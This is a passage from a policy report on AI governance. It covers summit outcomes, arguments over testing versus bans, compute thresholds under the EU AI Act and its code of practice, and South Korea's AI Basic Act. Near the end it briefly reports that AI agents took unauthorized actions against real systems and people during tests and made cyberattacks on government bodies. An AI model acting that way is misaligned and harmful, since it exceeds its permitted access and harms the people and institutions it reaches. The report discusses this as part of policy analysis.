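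Ó hÉigeartaigh criticized the organizers, writing that they had "excised" the discussion of risk rather than just deprioritizing it. Sessions on security threats and company frameworks took place in hotels around the city, and the new scientific report was discussed in a back room. He also found the discussion of present harms "notably muted", which weakens the best argument for the shift. The practical results on energy and work were mostly observatories, which will gather useful information that nobody is required to act on.

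The harm to the threshold work is easier to see. At Seoul, the ministers had made everyone responsible for the proposals without putting anyone in charge. The plan's only deadline was the French summit, and once that passed, the work had none. No single government had broken a promise, because the plan was only a shared ambition. Blaming France alone would be unfair, since Britain and South Korea had led the summit that produced such a loose arrangement.

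Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed moving discussion of severe risks from the big summits to a separate process. The British and American institutes would start it, and their allies could join later through the international network of institutes. Singapore, which has good relations with both China and the West, might act as a go-between. He thought Washington would accept such a narrow program more readily than broad regulation. The program would leave out most of the countries that Paris had brought in, at least at first.

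### New Delhi and Évian

India drew in still more countries at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Eighty-six countries and two international organizations signed the declaration, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91 countries and organizations. The list in ThePrint (2026) includes the United States, Britain and China. France, Canada, South Korea and the EU also signed.

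The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) opens with the principle of "welfare for all, happiness for all". It calls for secure and trustworthy AI but, as Daily Sabah reported, contains no concrete commitments, so it cannot have set a new deadline for the threshold work. Investment was again a prominent result, and the headline of *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) mentions a $200 billion boost for India. Britain signed the declaration despite having complained that the Paris text lacked practical clarity.

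Four months later, frontier AI came up in a smaller group, at the G7 summit that France hosted in Évian from June 15 to 17, 2026. The G7 is a club of large industrial democracies that includes Britain, Canada and the United States. The week before, Trump had told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, citing national security. Security experts feared that one of these models, Mythos, which finds software flaws so that defenders can fix them, could also help attackers. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that the order led to talks on a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allied countries access to such models.

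The heads of several AI companies took part. According to the G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto, company founders and chief executives had not joined such a session with G7 leaders before. The participants discussed access to frontier models and the danger of cyberterrorism. The working lunch's official title was "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption", according to the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank.

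The leaders were therefore talking about dangerous capabilities again. The United States had decided alone, without the joint thresholds planned at Seoul, that some models were too dangerous to share, and its allies were discussing how to get access to them.

The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of frontier AI, and asked the G7's group of cyber experts to share information and identify good practices. South Korea supported the statement as a partner country. These officials specialize in finance and cybersecurity, and are not the obvious people to judge whether a model could evade human oversight or help someone make a biological weapon. The statement did not mention capability thresholds. Tanner and colleagues add that the summit texts left out the Hiroshima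 AI Process, the G7's own voluntary scheme for reporting on how companies manage AI risks, although officials had updated it only a month before.

### Who is responsible for the thresholds now?

No international body appears to have taken over the task. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, but its co-chairs made no policy recommendations in their first report because they feared politicizing the evidence. The UN also held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 and invited all 193 member states. The Dialogue currently has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

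The United States has something closer to a working threshold. An executive order of June 2, 2026, which Tanner and colleagues describe, created a process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Because the process is classified, allied governments cannot easily check what the threshold is and are even less able to help set it.

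The next chance to revive the Seoul plan is the Geneva summit, which Switzerland will host on June 21 and 22, 2027 (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). The Swiss minister Albert Rösti wants AI governance to put people at the center, but in October 2026, members of parliament from every political group called for the summit to focus mainly on global AI risks (Schurter, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, 2026). If the summit takes that focus, governments could return to the thresholds three years after they first promised to work on them.

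## Why did these governments choose testing over a ban?

The six governments probably chose testing mainly because a ban in one country would do little about models built in another, and because they wanted to use those models. Ministers have also said the danger is too poorly understood for strict laws, a reason that was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. Dependence on the United States and hopes for a domestic industry mattered to some governments, but the evidence for those motives is less direct.

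### What these governments do ban

None of the six governments objects to bans as such. The EU's AI Act prohibits "social scoring", which means rating people by their behavior or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment. It also prohibits AI that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions, and emotion recognition at work and in schools except for medical or safety reasons. Some of the Act's prohibitions already apply, according to the European Commission, and they cover France and every other member state.

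Britain has banned the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as the country's AI minister, Narayan (2026) said he was proud of the ban. Singapore has prohibitions too, and Schwab and colleagues classify all of them as outright bans, meaning the conduct is illegal under any conditions.

Most bans on AI concern what people do with it. A European city may not score its residents, for example, but a company may still build a model that could. In the twenty jurisdictions they studied, Schwab and colleagues found nearly four times as many prohibitions on conduct as on what a system can do. They point out that the bans cluster where the law already forbids the underlying act, identifies who is bound by it and has a way to enforce it. Legislators then need only an amendment to cover the AI version.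 A legislature that wanted to ban a model for being able to help make a biological weapon would have no such law to build on.

European institutions debated whether to ban AI models that can generate sexual deepfakes, which would come close to banning a capability. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, at first thought existing law was sufficient. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to add a specific prohibition on AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes without consent or that produce child sexual abuse material. By then the harm was familiar and easy to describe, while the dangers discussed at Bletchley Park and Seoul were mostly still predictions. None of the six governments banned building models that might cause those dangers.

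### Little leverage over foreign developers

In July 2026, the British MP Charlie Maynard suggested to Narayan that Britain could not prevent the release of frontier models. Narayan agreed, saying "We cannot stop those models," according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either, and that these were spreading openly. The committee, since renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, accepted the basic point in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which found that companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the most advanced models.

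Narayan went further and told MPs that none of the leading companies was in Britain "from an incorporation or training point of view". That is doubtful for Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Britain could at least hinder the work of DeepMind's British staff, although Alphabet could move that work elsewhere.

Weak leverage is a better explanation for Singapore or Canada than for the EU. Any company selling a general-purpose model in the EU has to follow EU law. Schwab and colleagues note that the EU's AI Office can demand changes to a model, restrict its sale or have it withdrawn. The EU therefore had some power over foreign developers and used it to impose duties. South Korea has a much smaller market, but its law also imposes duties on developers of the largest models.

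Another problem with this explanation is that weak leverage shows why a ban would be ineffective, but not why a government would object to passing one. If no company in Singapore trains frontier models, a Singaporean ban on doing so would achieve almost nothing, but the country would also give up almost nothing. Governments pass plenty of symbolic laws that have little downside.

### An illustration with numbers

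A simple cost-benefit model, with invented numbers, illustrates how these considerations fit together. Let R be the total risk that a country faces from frontier AI, wherever companies build it. A ban at home removes a share s of that risk but loses the country benefits worth B, so it is worth sR − B. Testing removes a share q by changing other people's decisions, for example when its findings lead a developer to repair a weak safeguard. Testing costs C, so it is worth qR − C, while doing nothing is worth zero.

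Suppose R = 100, s = 0.01, B = 5, q = 0.03 and C = 0.5. The first row of the table shows the result for these values, and each other row changes one of them.

| Situation | Ban (sR − B) | Testing (qR − C) |
|---|---|---|
| One country acts alone | 1 − 5 = −4 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 |
| A coalition raises s to 0.4 | 40 − 5 = 35 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 |
| One country acts alone, but R is 1,000 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 30 − 0.5 = 29.5 |
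| One country acts alone, and nobody acts on its tests (q = 0) | 1 − 5 = −4 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

With the original numbers, a ban becomes better than testing once s exceeds q + (B − C)/R, which is 0.03 + 0.045, or 7.5% of the total risk. A country that hosts no frontier developer is unlikely to reach that figure alone. A large enough coalition might, which is why campaigners for a ban work so hard for an international agreement.

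In the third row, a government that comes to believe the danger is ten times greater will still prefer testing if it has to choose between testing and a ban that removes only 1% of the risk. But a ban is now better than doing nothing, and the government can do both. If the effects add up, the two together are worth 34.5.

The model omits American retaliation. It also assumes that joining a coalition is no harder for a country than acting alone, although persuading other governments to join and stay would take most of the effort. A ban might influence other countries by example, in which case s is too low. Testing could do harm by reassuring people about an AI model that later turns out to be dangerous. Finally, the model subtracts lost growth from the risk of catastrophe as if the two were interchangeable, which many people who want a ban would reject.

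The case for testing also depends heavily on q, which nobody has measured. In a House of Lords debate on superintelligence in January 2026, the minister Baroness Lloyd said that companies were using the AI Security Institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Her statement suggests that q is above zero, but it is the government's account of its own institute.

### Uncertainty about the danger

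Rishi Sunak was prime minister when Britain chose testing. In a speech a week before the Bletchley summit, he said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He also wanted the government to test models because only their developers were doing so at the time, and he did not want them "marking their own homework", particularly on national security. The government had already put £100 million into a taskforce to find out what the models could do.

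Other governments have made similar arguments. The European Commission wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a reply to an EU advisory body, that rules for a fast-changing technology must be flexible, and pointed out that it can itself update parts of the AI Act. According to Schwab and colleagues, Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI recommends that developers report incidents above a certain level of seriousness, but does not specify that level. Singapore may not yet know where to draw the line, or it may want to keep its rules light.

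The best argument from uncertainty is that a court would struggle to enforce a ban on something that scientists cannot define. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer to Parliament, the minister said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" around superintelligence, though its possible development had to be taken seriously. Gregor Schmid, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, similarly said in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) that superintelligence is not a defined legal concept. But the capability thresholds discussed at Seoul were no better defined, and a ban on training above a set amount of computation, as Miotti proposed, would not need a definition of superintelligence.

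Sunak's uncertainty led to testing because he had already decided that innovation should get the benefit of the doubt. Britain, he said, would "always have a presumption to encourage" innovation. Without that presumption, the same uncertainty could have justified a default prohibition just as well.

### Growth and access to the models

Sunak said that leading the world in safe AI would attract jobs and investment, so for him testing was also an economic policy. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that the institute had tested more than 30 models and that "we think this is the best way to proceed". She then mentioned the government's sovereign AI unit, which is investing over £500 million in British start-ups, and went further than Sunak by arguing that being competitive in AI would keep the country "safest of all". If she is right, a ban would make Britain less safe as well as poorer.

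The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labor productivity growth. The committee puts this at up to £38 billion of additional output each year. It also says the country will get these benefits only if people trust AI, which is an economic argument for testing.

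Other governments treated growth and safety as parts of one policy. South Korea's 2025 law puts development before trust in its full title, the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of a Trust Foundation. Canada signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which paired innovation with safety, and its safety institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Schwab and colleagues observe that much AI policy in these countries aims to secure a fair share of AI's benefits, and that many governments consider this the more pressing half of the problem. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) advise middle powers to concentrate on adopting frontier AI, a race they think these countries can win.

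How much a ban would reduce growth depends on what it covers. On the morning of his speech, Sunak had visited an eye hospital that was using AI to diagnose blindness and predict heart attacks from a single picture of the eye. A ban on superintelligence would not affect that tool or the chatbots and coding agents that companies already use. A ban on all frontier development would reduce growth far more. Ministers who respond to a proposed ban on superintelligence by listing the benefits of AI are arguing against a broader ban than the one proposed.

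Britain also wanted access to the models for testing. According to Narayan, it is the only country outside the United States that can examine the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He told MPs that no law required this access and that Britain had won it through its institute's expertise. He called it a "very tenuous ability" and argued that anyone who wants to change the arrangement should first consider whether Britain would keep its access.

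Narayan was talking about a law on access, but it is reasonable to infer that a ban would make the companies stop cooperating, because a company that shares its models voluntarily can stop whenever it likes. In the illustration, a ban would then reduce q, and the government would still lose B. If Narayan is right that no other middle power has such access, this can explain only Britain's choice.

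### Dependence on the United States

Britain relies on American suppliers for chips as well as for models to test. Narayan told the committee that a country without NVIDIA chips cannot run AI systems, and that one of his first acts as minister was to negotiate for 100,000 of them. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, noted that the United States had recently delayed British access to some advanced models. Narayan replied with a long-term plan to secure enough chips now, find more suppliers, and build British products in selected fields.

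A government in that position has reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that an American developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can quickly enlist the US administration against it. He adds that European governments now have to fear outright retaliation. Vance's warning in Paris makes this plausible. But Narayan did not say that Britain had avoided a ban for fear of the American reaction, and ministers have little to gain from saying so.

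Fear of the Trump administration cannot have been the original reason for choosing testing. Britain chose it in 2023, and the other governments endorsed the same course at Bletchley Park and Seoul, when the US government was setting up its own safety institute and signing the same texts. That fear more likely discouraged governments from going further after 2025, once the thresholds had disappeared from the summit agenda. But the EU did not repeal its duties for general-purpose models after Vance's speech.

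Dependence could even make a government want to stop AI. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht suggests that countries with poor prospects in an AI-driven economy might try to slow its development, perhaps through the long supply chain for computing hardware. South Korea has a stronger position in that chain than Britain. Narayan told MPs that chips account for 70% to 75% of the value of a data center, and that much of this money ultimately goes to Taiwan and Korea. American companies therefore depend on Asian suppliers too. Leicht thinks using this leverage would be "economically suicidal", which may be why governments have preferred to bargain for access. The research group Forethought recommends that governments insist on the same commercial terms as American companies.

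### Hopes for a domestic industry

France's position is clearest in a paper it wrote with Germany and Italy in November 2023, about two weeks after the Bletchley summit. EU negotiators were then deciding how the AI Act should treat foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build their products. According to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research center, the European Parliament wanted binding requirements. The Commission had proposed a two-tier system, and Spain was pushing for one on behalf of the member states. TIME reported that the two-tier system was meant as a compromise between the two sides.

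In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), Italy, France and Germany proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing how its model works, what it can do and what its limits are. The card might give the model's size, its intended use, and the results of studies on bias and security. A public body could help write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could create them after a further assessment if the authorities found that developers had repeatedly broken the transparency rules and failed to correct the problem.

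This plan would have required developers to disclose relevant information about any dangerous capability their tests revealed. It set no level of danger at which they would have to add safeguards or stop. Six months later, at Seoul, companies promised triggers of this kind, which went further than what France had asked for.

The three governments were open about their industrial motive. They wanted rules under which "European players can emerge and carry our voice and values" in a global race. Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, said Europe had to regulate applications rather than the technology itself if it wanted to play in the "top AI league", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023).

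These governments also argued on principle that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. If this were true, it would rule out every ban on a capability. The argument works well for social scoring, where the harm depends on who uses the system and for what, but badly for biological weapons. Schwab and colleagues explain that training gives a model its capabilities, and every product built on the model inherits them. A regulator who looked only at applications would have to find the same danger separately in each product.

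Many observers suspected that France was protecting Mistral, which had complained about the cost of complying with the law. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reported that Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had joined the company, warned that the Act could kill it. The suspicion is reasonable, but the joint paper names no company, and two other governments signed it. The final law kept a stricter tier for the most powerful models, against the three governments' wishes. The negotiators' positions that Stanford CRFM described differed over how many duties to impose, and none was a ban.

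Hopes for a national champion cannot explain all six cases, since Singapore had no company like Mistral to protect and still chose testing. Britain is an intermediate case. Narayan told MPs in July 2026 that the government was not trying to spend huge sums on a frontier language model and preferred fields such as drug discovery and computer vision. By the autumn, Breese reported, he was saying that Britain lacked the infrastructure to build superintelligence but that he wanted more data centers to provide "a minimal level of sovereign capability".

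This helps explain why a country might object to a ban that would stop nothing today. A government that hopes to build advanced models later would give up that option. B in the illustration can therefore be substantial even for a country with no frontier developer.

### How the official reasons changed

British ministers have kept roughly the same policy since 2023, but their main reason for it has changed. Sunak said that too little was known, described loss of control over AI as one of "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and told people not to lose sleep over it. In July 2026 Narayan still considered an existential catastrophe unlikely, but he called AI's dangers "the single most important set of risks for our country". He argued against trying to stop the models on the grounds that Britain was unable to do so.

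If uncertainty had been the main obstacle to a ban, the government should have moved closer to one as its concern grew. It had not done so by September, when it said that a bill to ban superintelligence was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). It was, however, exploring narrower national security measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The third row of the illustration shows the same pattern, because testing stays ahead when R rises and s does not. This is only weak evidence about motives, since Sunak led a Conservative government and Narayan serves in a Labour one, and the two may have had different reasons for the same policy.

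The laws, frameworks and institutes of Canada, South Korea and Singapore show what each government chose but reveal much less about why. A government could adopt a voluntary framework out of scientific caution, concern for local business or a wish to stay on good terms with Washington, and the framework would look much the same whatever the motive.

### Leicht's case for governing deployment

Leicht thinks that middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop frontier AI. He criticizes AI safety advocates, who he thinks treat these countries as a means of influencing the two great powers. He counts the EU's law as one such attempt to influence development. The law formally sets conditions for entering a market, but it in effect regulates development when a company has to change how it develops a model to meet them.

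He gives several reasons why this can't work. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of the AI Act, and he doubts it would enforce any rule that seriously burdened an American developer. Rules of this kind work best when mid-level officials can settle them quietly, as they once did with data protection, and AI is now too prominent for that. He also sees no way the US government would let other countries decide its AI policy. If a coalition were strong enough to force the US to comply, he thinks each member would have a lot to gain by defecting.

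Leicht adds that pressing Washington on global AI safety does damage. A country that uses its limited influence this way has less left for its own interests, and American opponents of regulation can dismiss safety rules as a European import. He thinks middle powers should instead prepare for the models that are coming anyway. They should defend themselves against criminals and terrorists who use AI, speed up protective technologies, and plan for an economy in which income moves from local workers to American companies that they cannot easily tax.

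He concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, is a very effective tool, but he doubts whether the EU would enforce it against determined American opposition. The EU could prove this political prediction wrong by enforcing a costly requirement.

Schwab and colleagues reply that these governments have "already made the pivot that Leicht recommends". Most of the rules in their survey cover how organizations buy, deploy and use AI, and outside the EU and South Korea almost none apply to a developer before it releases a model. They see this as deliberate rather than a failed attempt to regulate frontier developers. If they are right, Leicht's criticism applies to the advocates and the EU but has little bearing on what most middle powers do.

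The reply does not show that outside pressure on developers would work, and Schwab and colleagues present their survey as separate from the debate over what countries should do. But Leicht overlooks their practical conclusion that many middle powers already have bodies that can evaluate models, and that a government can attach consequences to the findings under its own law without waiting for an international agreement. Leicht's doubts also apply to whether American developers would comply.

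Britain's government has moved towards Leicht's position in one respect. Narayan told MPs that the country had to prepare for "resilience and hardness" against risks it could no longer contain. In September 2026 he said testing was not enough and countries had to build up their defences, according to Stan's *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (2026).

Recent incidents have exposed a gap in rules on deployment, which don't cover AI agents that are still being tested. In July 2026, Britain's institute and two frontier developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real systems and people during capability tests, as Schwab and colleagues report. Breese describes cyberattacks by agents from American laboratories on government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. Canada can regulate how its own ministries use an AI agent,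 but that wouldn't restrict an agent that an American company is still testing. Canada surely needs better cyber defenses, as Leicht would answer, but they would have to hold against models that Canadian officials may never have had a chance to examine.

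## Where does crossing a threshold have legal consequences?

Of the six governments, only the European Union and South Korea have laws that give a developer new duties when its model crosses a threshold. The EU's law also applies in France. Both laws define the threshold by training computation and require the developer to assess and reduce its model's risks. Neither law automatically halts training after a dangerous test result. The EU's comes closer, because the European Commission has had the power since August 2, 2026 to take a model off the European market and fine its developer.

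Binding rules of this kind are unusual. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law, and that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

### How a model comes under the EU's stricter rules

The EU's AI Act has basic rules for all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation, and stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". Systemic risk comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could cause widespread harm, for example to public health or security.

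According to *Article 51* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, a model enters the stricter category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Computation is therefore only evidence of capability, and a developer can dispute the presumption.

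The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. Because developers plan their training runs in advance, the deadline can fall before training has finished. The developer may argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission publishes a list of the models classed as posing systemic risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains.

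The Commission can also designate a model that took less computation to train, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission says its criteria include capability tests, the number of users and the model's access to tools. A test result can therefore help bring a model under the stricter rules. But designation only imposes duties, and the developer can keep training and selling the model while carrying them out.

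### What a compute threshold catches and misses

Developers can estimate training compute in advance with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

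For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

A training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations is 3.6 times the EU threshold but 36% of the reported South Korean threshold of 10^26. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, but South Korea's rules for the largest models would not apply. A model with the same number of parameters would cross the EU threshold after about 4 trillion training tokens and the South Korean one after about 42 trillion.

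A fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated. If the compute behind leading models grows fourfold each year, as Heim and Koessler estimate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, and models well behind the frontier then start to cross the threshold too. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice had assumed that the strict rules would apply to between 5 and 15 developers. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, adding measures of capability, and giving developers a quick way to contest their classification. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary, but it was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated July 27, 2026.

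The threshold can also miss dangerous models. Suppose the developer uses its large model to write one trillion tokens of text, then uses that text to help train a small model with 20 billion parameters, a technique called distillation. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10^23 operations in total. Training the small model on 15 trillion tokens, including the generated ones, takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The total of 2.6 × 10^24 is about a quarter of the EU threshold, so the small model would fall below it even if it had acquired some of the large model's dangerous capabilities. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) named distillation, greater efficiency and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as reasons why compute thresholds were losing their value.

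Abilities gained after training are a further problem. The Act's total includes fine-tuning before release, but not the compute used to run the model. If the large model reasons for 100,000 tokens before answering instead of 1,000, it uses about a hundred times as much compute on the answer, but its training total stays at 3.6 × 10^25. Better software tools can also make it more capable without changing the total. The EU's strict duties already apply to this model, so its developer would have to consider the added risk. If the small model gained new abilities in the same way, the Commission would have to notice them and designate the model before those duties applied.

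### What developers must do

Developers of models with systemic risk have four additional duties, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, which reproduces the law:

- Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it.
- Record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
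- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The risks include chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But the Act does not specify how capable a model must be in any of these areas to count as too dangerous. After a result like the one in the hypothetical novice trial, a developer would have to assess and reduce the risk, but could not determine from the Act whether twelve successes against five made the model too dangerous.

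### The code of practice

The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. It gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it that year, but Meta declined.

A developer that signs the safety chapter must write a framework with "risk tiers", or levels of danger, and describe the safeguards it would need at each one. The developer also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, which could give the AI Office some warning. The framework must be ready at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

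During training and afterwards, the developer runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example whenever compute passes a certain level. Before release it carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyzes each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts the assessment again.

Signatories to the code also commit to using this assessment to decide whether to keep developing, selling or using a model, according to the copy on the Future of Life Institute's website. They may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. If not, they must first make the risks acceptable, if necessary by holding the model back or withdrawing it.

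Suppose the developer in the example had set a tier at twice as many novices succeeding with the model as without it. Twelve succeed with it and five without, a ratio of 2.4, so the model reaches the tier and the developer adds the filters its framework requires. When the trial is repeated, only six people succeed with the model. The developer may now judge the risk acceptable and release the model. If no filter had worked, the developer would have had to stop.

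This is a complete evaluation-based trigger, and the consequences can include a halt to development. It closely resembles what the companies promised at Seoul and has a similar weakness, because the developer defines the tiers and judges whether the risk is acceptable. The main improvement is that the developer must show its framework and results to a regulator. Anthropic could not rewrite its framework, as it did in February 2026, without explaining the changes to the AI Office.

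The code's legal force is limited, however. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to its preamble, following a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a legal act, which could have extended the code's validity across the EU. Breaking the code is therefore not automatically illegal, but a developer that ignores it has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. That might be difficult if the developer has just released a model that is unacceptable under its own framework.

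### What the Commission can do

The duties for new models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models released before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Commission usually begins with a request for documents. If these are insufficient, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel.

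The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including access to its weights. The Commission can tell the developer to turn off logging, so that the company cannot see how officials are testing the model. The developer must also remove technical limits that would seriously interfere with the tests. A voluntary arrangement would rarely give testers this much access.

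After that, the Commission can request measures under *Article 93* of the AI Act. It can require safeguards if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also tell a developer to restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". During talks with the AI Office, the developer can offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding.

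A developer that ignores a request from the European Commission can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and give it at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

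If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence appears sufficient at first sight. This power comes from the implementing regulation, which took effect on August 10, 2026.

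This is the closest thing in EU law to a public evaluation-based trigger. A dangerous test result could quickly lead to a ban on sales. But officials would have to choose to use the power, and they would need to find an apparent breach of the law as well as a danger. A developer that had tested its model carefully and added strong safeguards might be within the law however capable the model was. If the safeguards were clearly too weak, the danger would be good evidence of a breach, because the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks.

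The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule, so Leicht's complaint that the EU keeps delaying enforcement is only partly right about these rules. The Digital Omnibus did postpone the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category based on what a system is for, until December 2, 2027 for listed sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

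The AI Office may lack the staff to use these powers well. The experts who drafted the safety chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They cited Britain's institute as a model for recruitment because it had hired leading researchers despite having no regulation to enforce.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's 2025 AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Parliament left the compute threshold to a presidential decree, and the reported figure is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The government can change a decree without a new law, so the threshold should be easier to keep up to date.

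Above the threshold, a developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of its AI system, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Schwab and colleagues found a duty to evaluate the model only in the EU, so they evidently do not count these requirements as one. A developer could perhaps assess the risks on paper, without a trial like the one with the novices.

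If a developer breaks the rules, the science minister can investigate and order it to stop or correct the violation. A developer that disobeys the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Failing to assess a risk does not itself lead to a fine, because the minister has to issue an order first. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for fines, so companies are unlikely to face any before late January 2027.

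A fine of this size would mean little to a leading American developer. The EU's maximum fine is never below €15 million, several hundred times as much. A public order from the minister could still embarrass a company or worry its Korean customers. Such an order would probably matter more to Naver or Samsung, which depend on good relations with the government.

### How close does either law come to a halt?

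| | EU AI Act | EU code of practice | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under the rules? | More than 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | The same, if the developer signs | A reported 10^26 operations |
| Who decides what level of capability is too dangerous? | Nobody in advance | The developer | Nobody in advance |
| What follows a dangerous test result? | The developer must reduce the risk | Safeguards, or a halt if they are not enough | The developer must reduce the risk |
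| Who can intervene? | The Commission, by restricting sales and imposing fines | The developer, under the eye of the AI Office | The science minister, by ordering an end to a violation |

Under both laws, crossing the compute threshold automatically triggers paperwork and testing requirements. A dangerous test result has no automatic consequences, so the developer or officials decide whether anything stops.

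The EU's explicit powers also concern the market. Article 93 lets the Commission tell a company to withdraw a model from sale in Europe, but it does not mention stopping a training run, and the company could go on training the next model in California. The Digital Omnibus similarly bans the sale and use of AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent, but its preamble says the ban should not prevent developers from building the technical capability.

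European rules can still affect models elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a company that signs the code may use the same safeguards everywhere, because the code's safety measures apply to the model itself and customizing a model for each market is expensive. Others doubt this, because much of what the EU requires is documentation, which a company can prepare for Europe without changing the model. The argument is more convincing for safeguards trained into the model than for filters, which a company can switch on in just one region.

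### The break-in at Hugging Face

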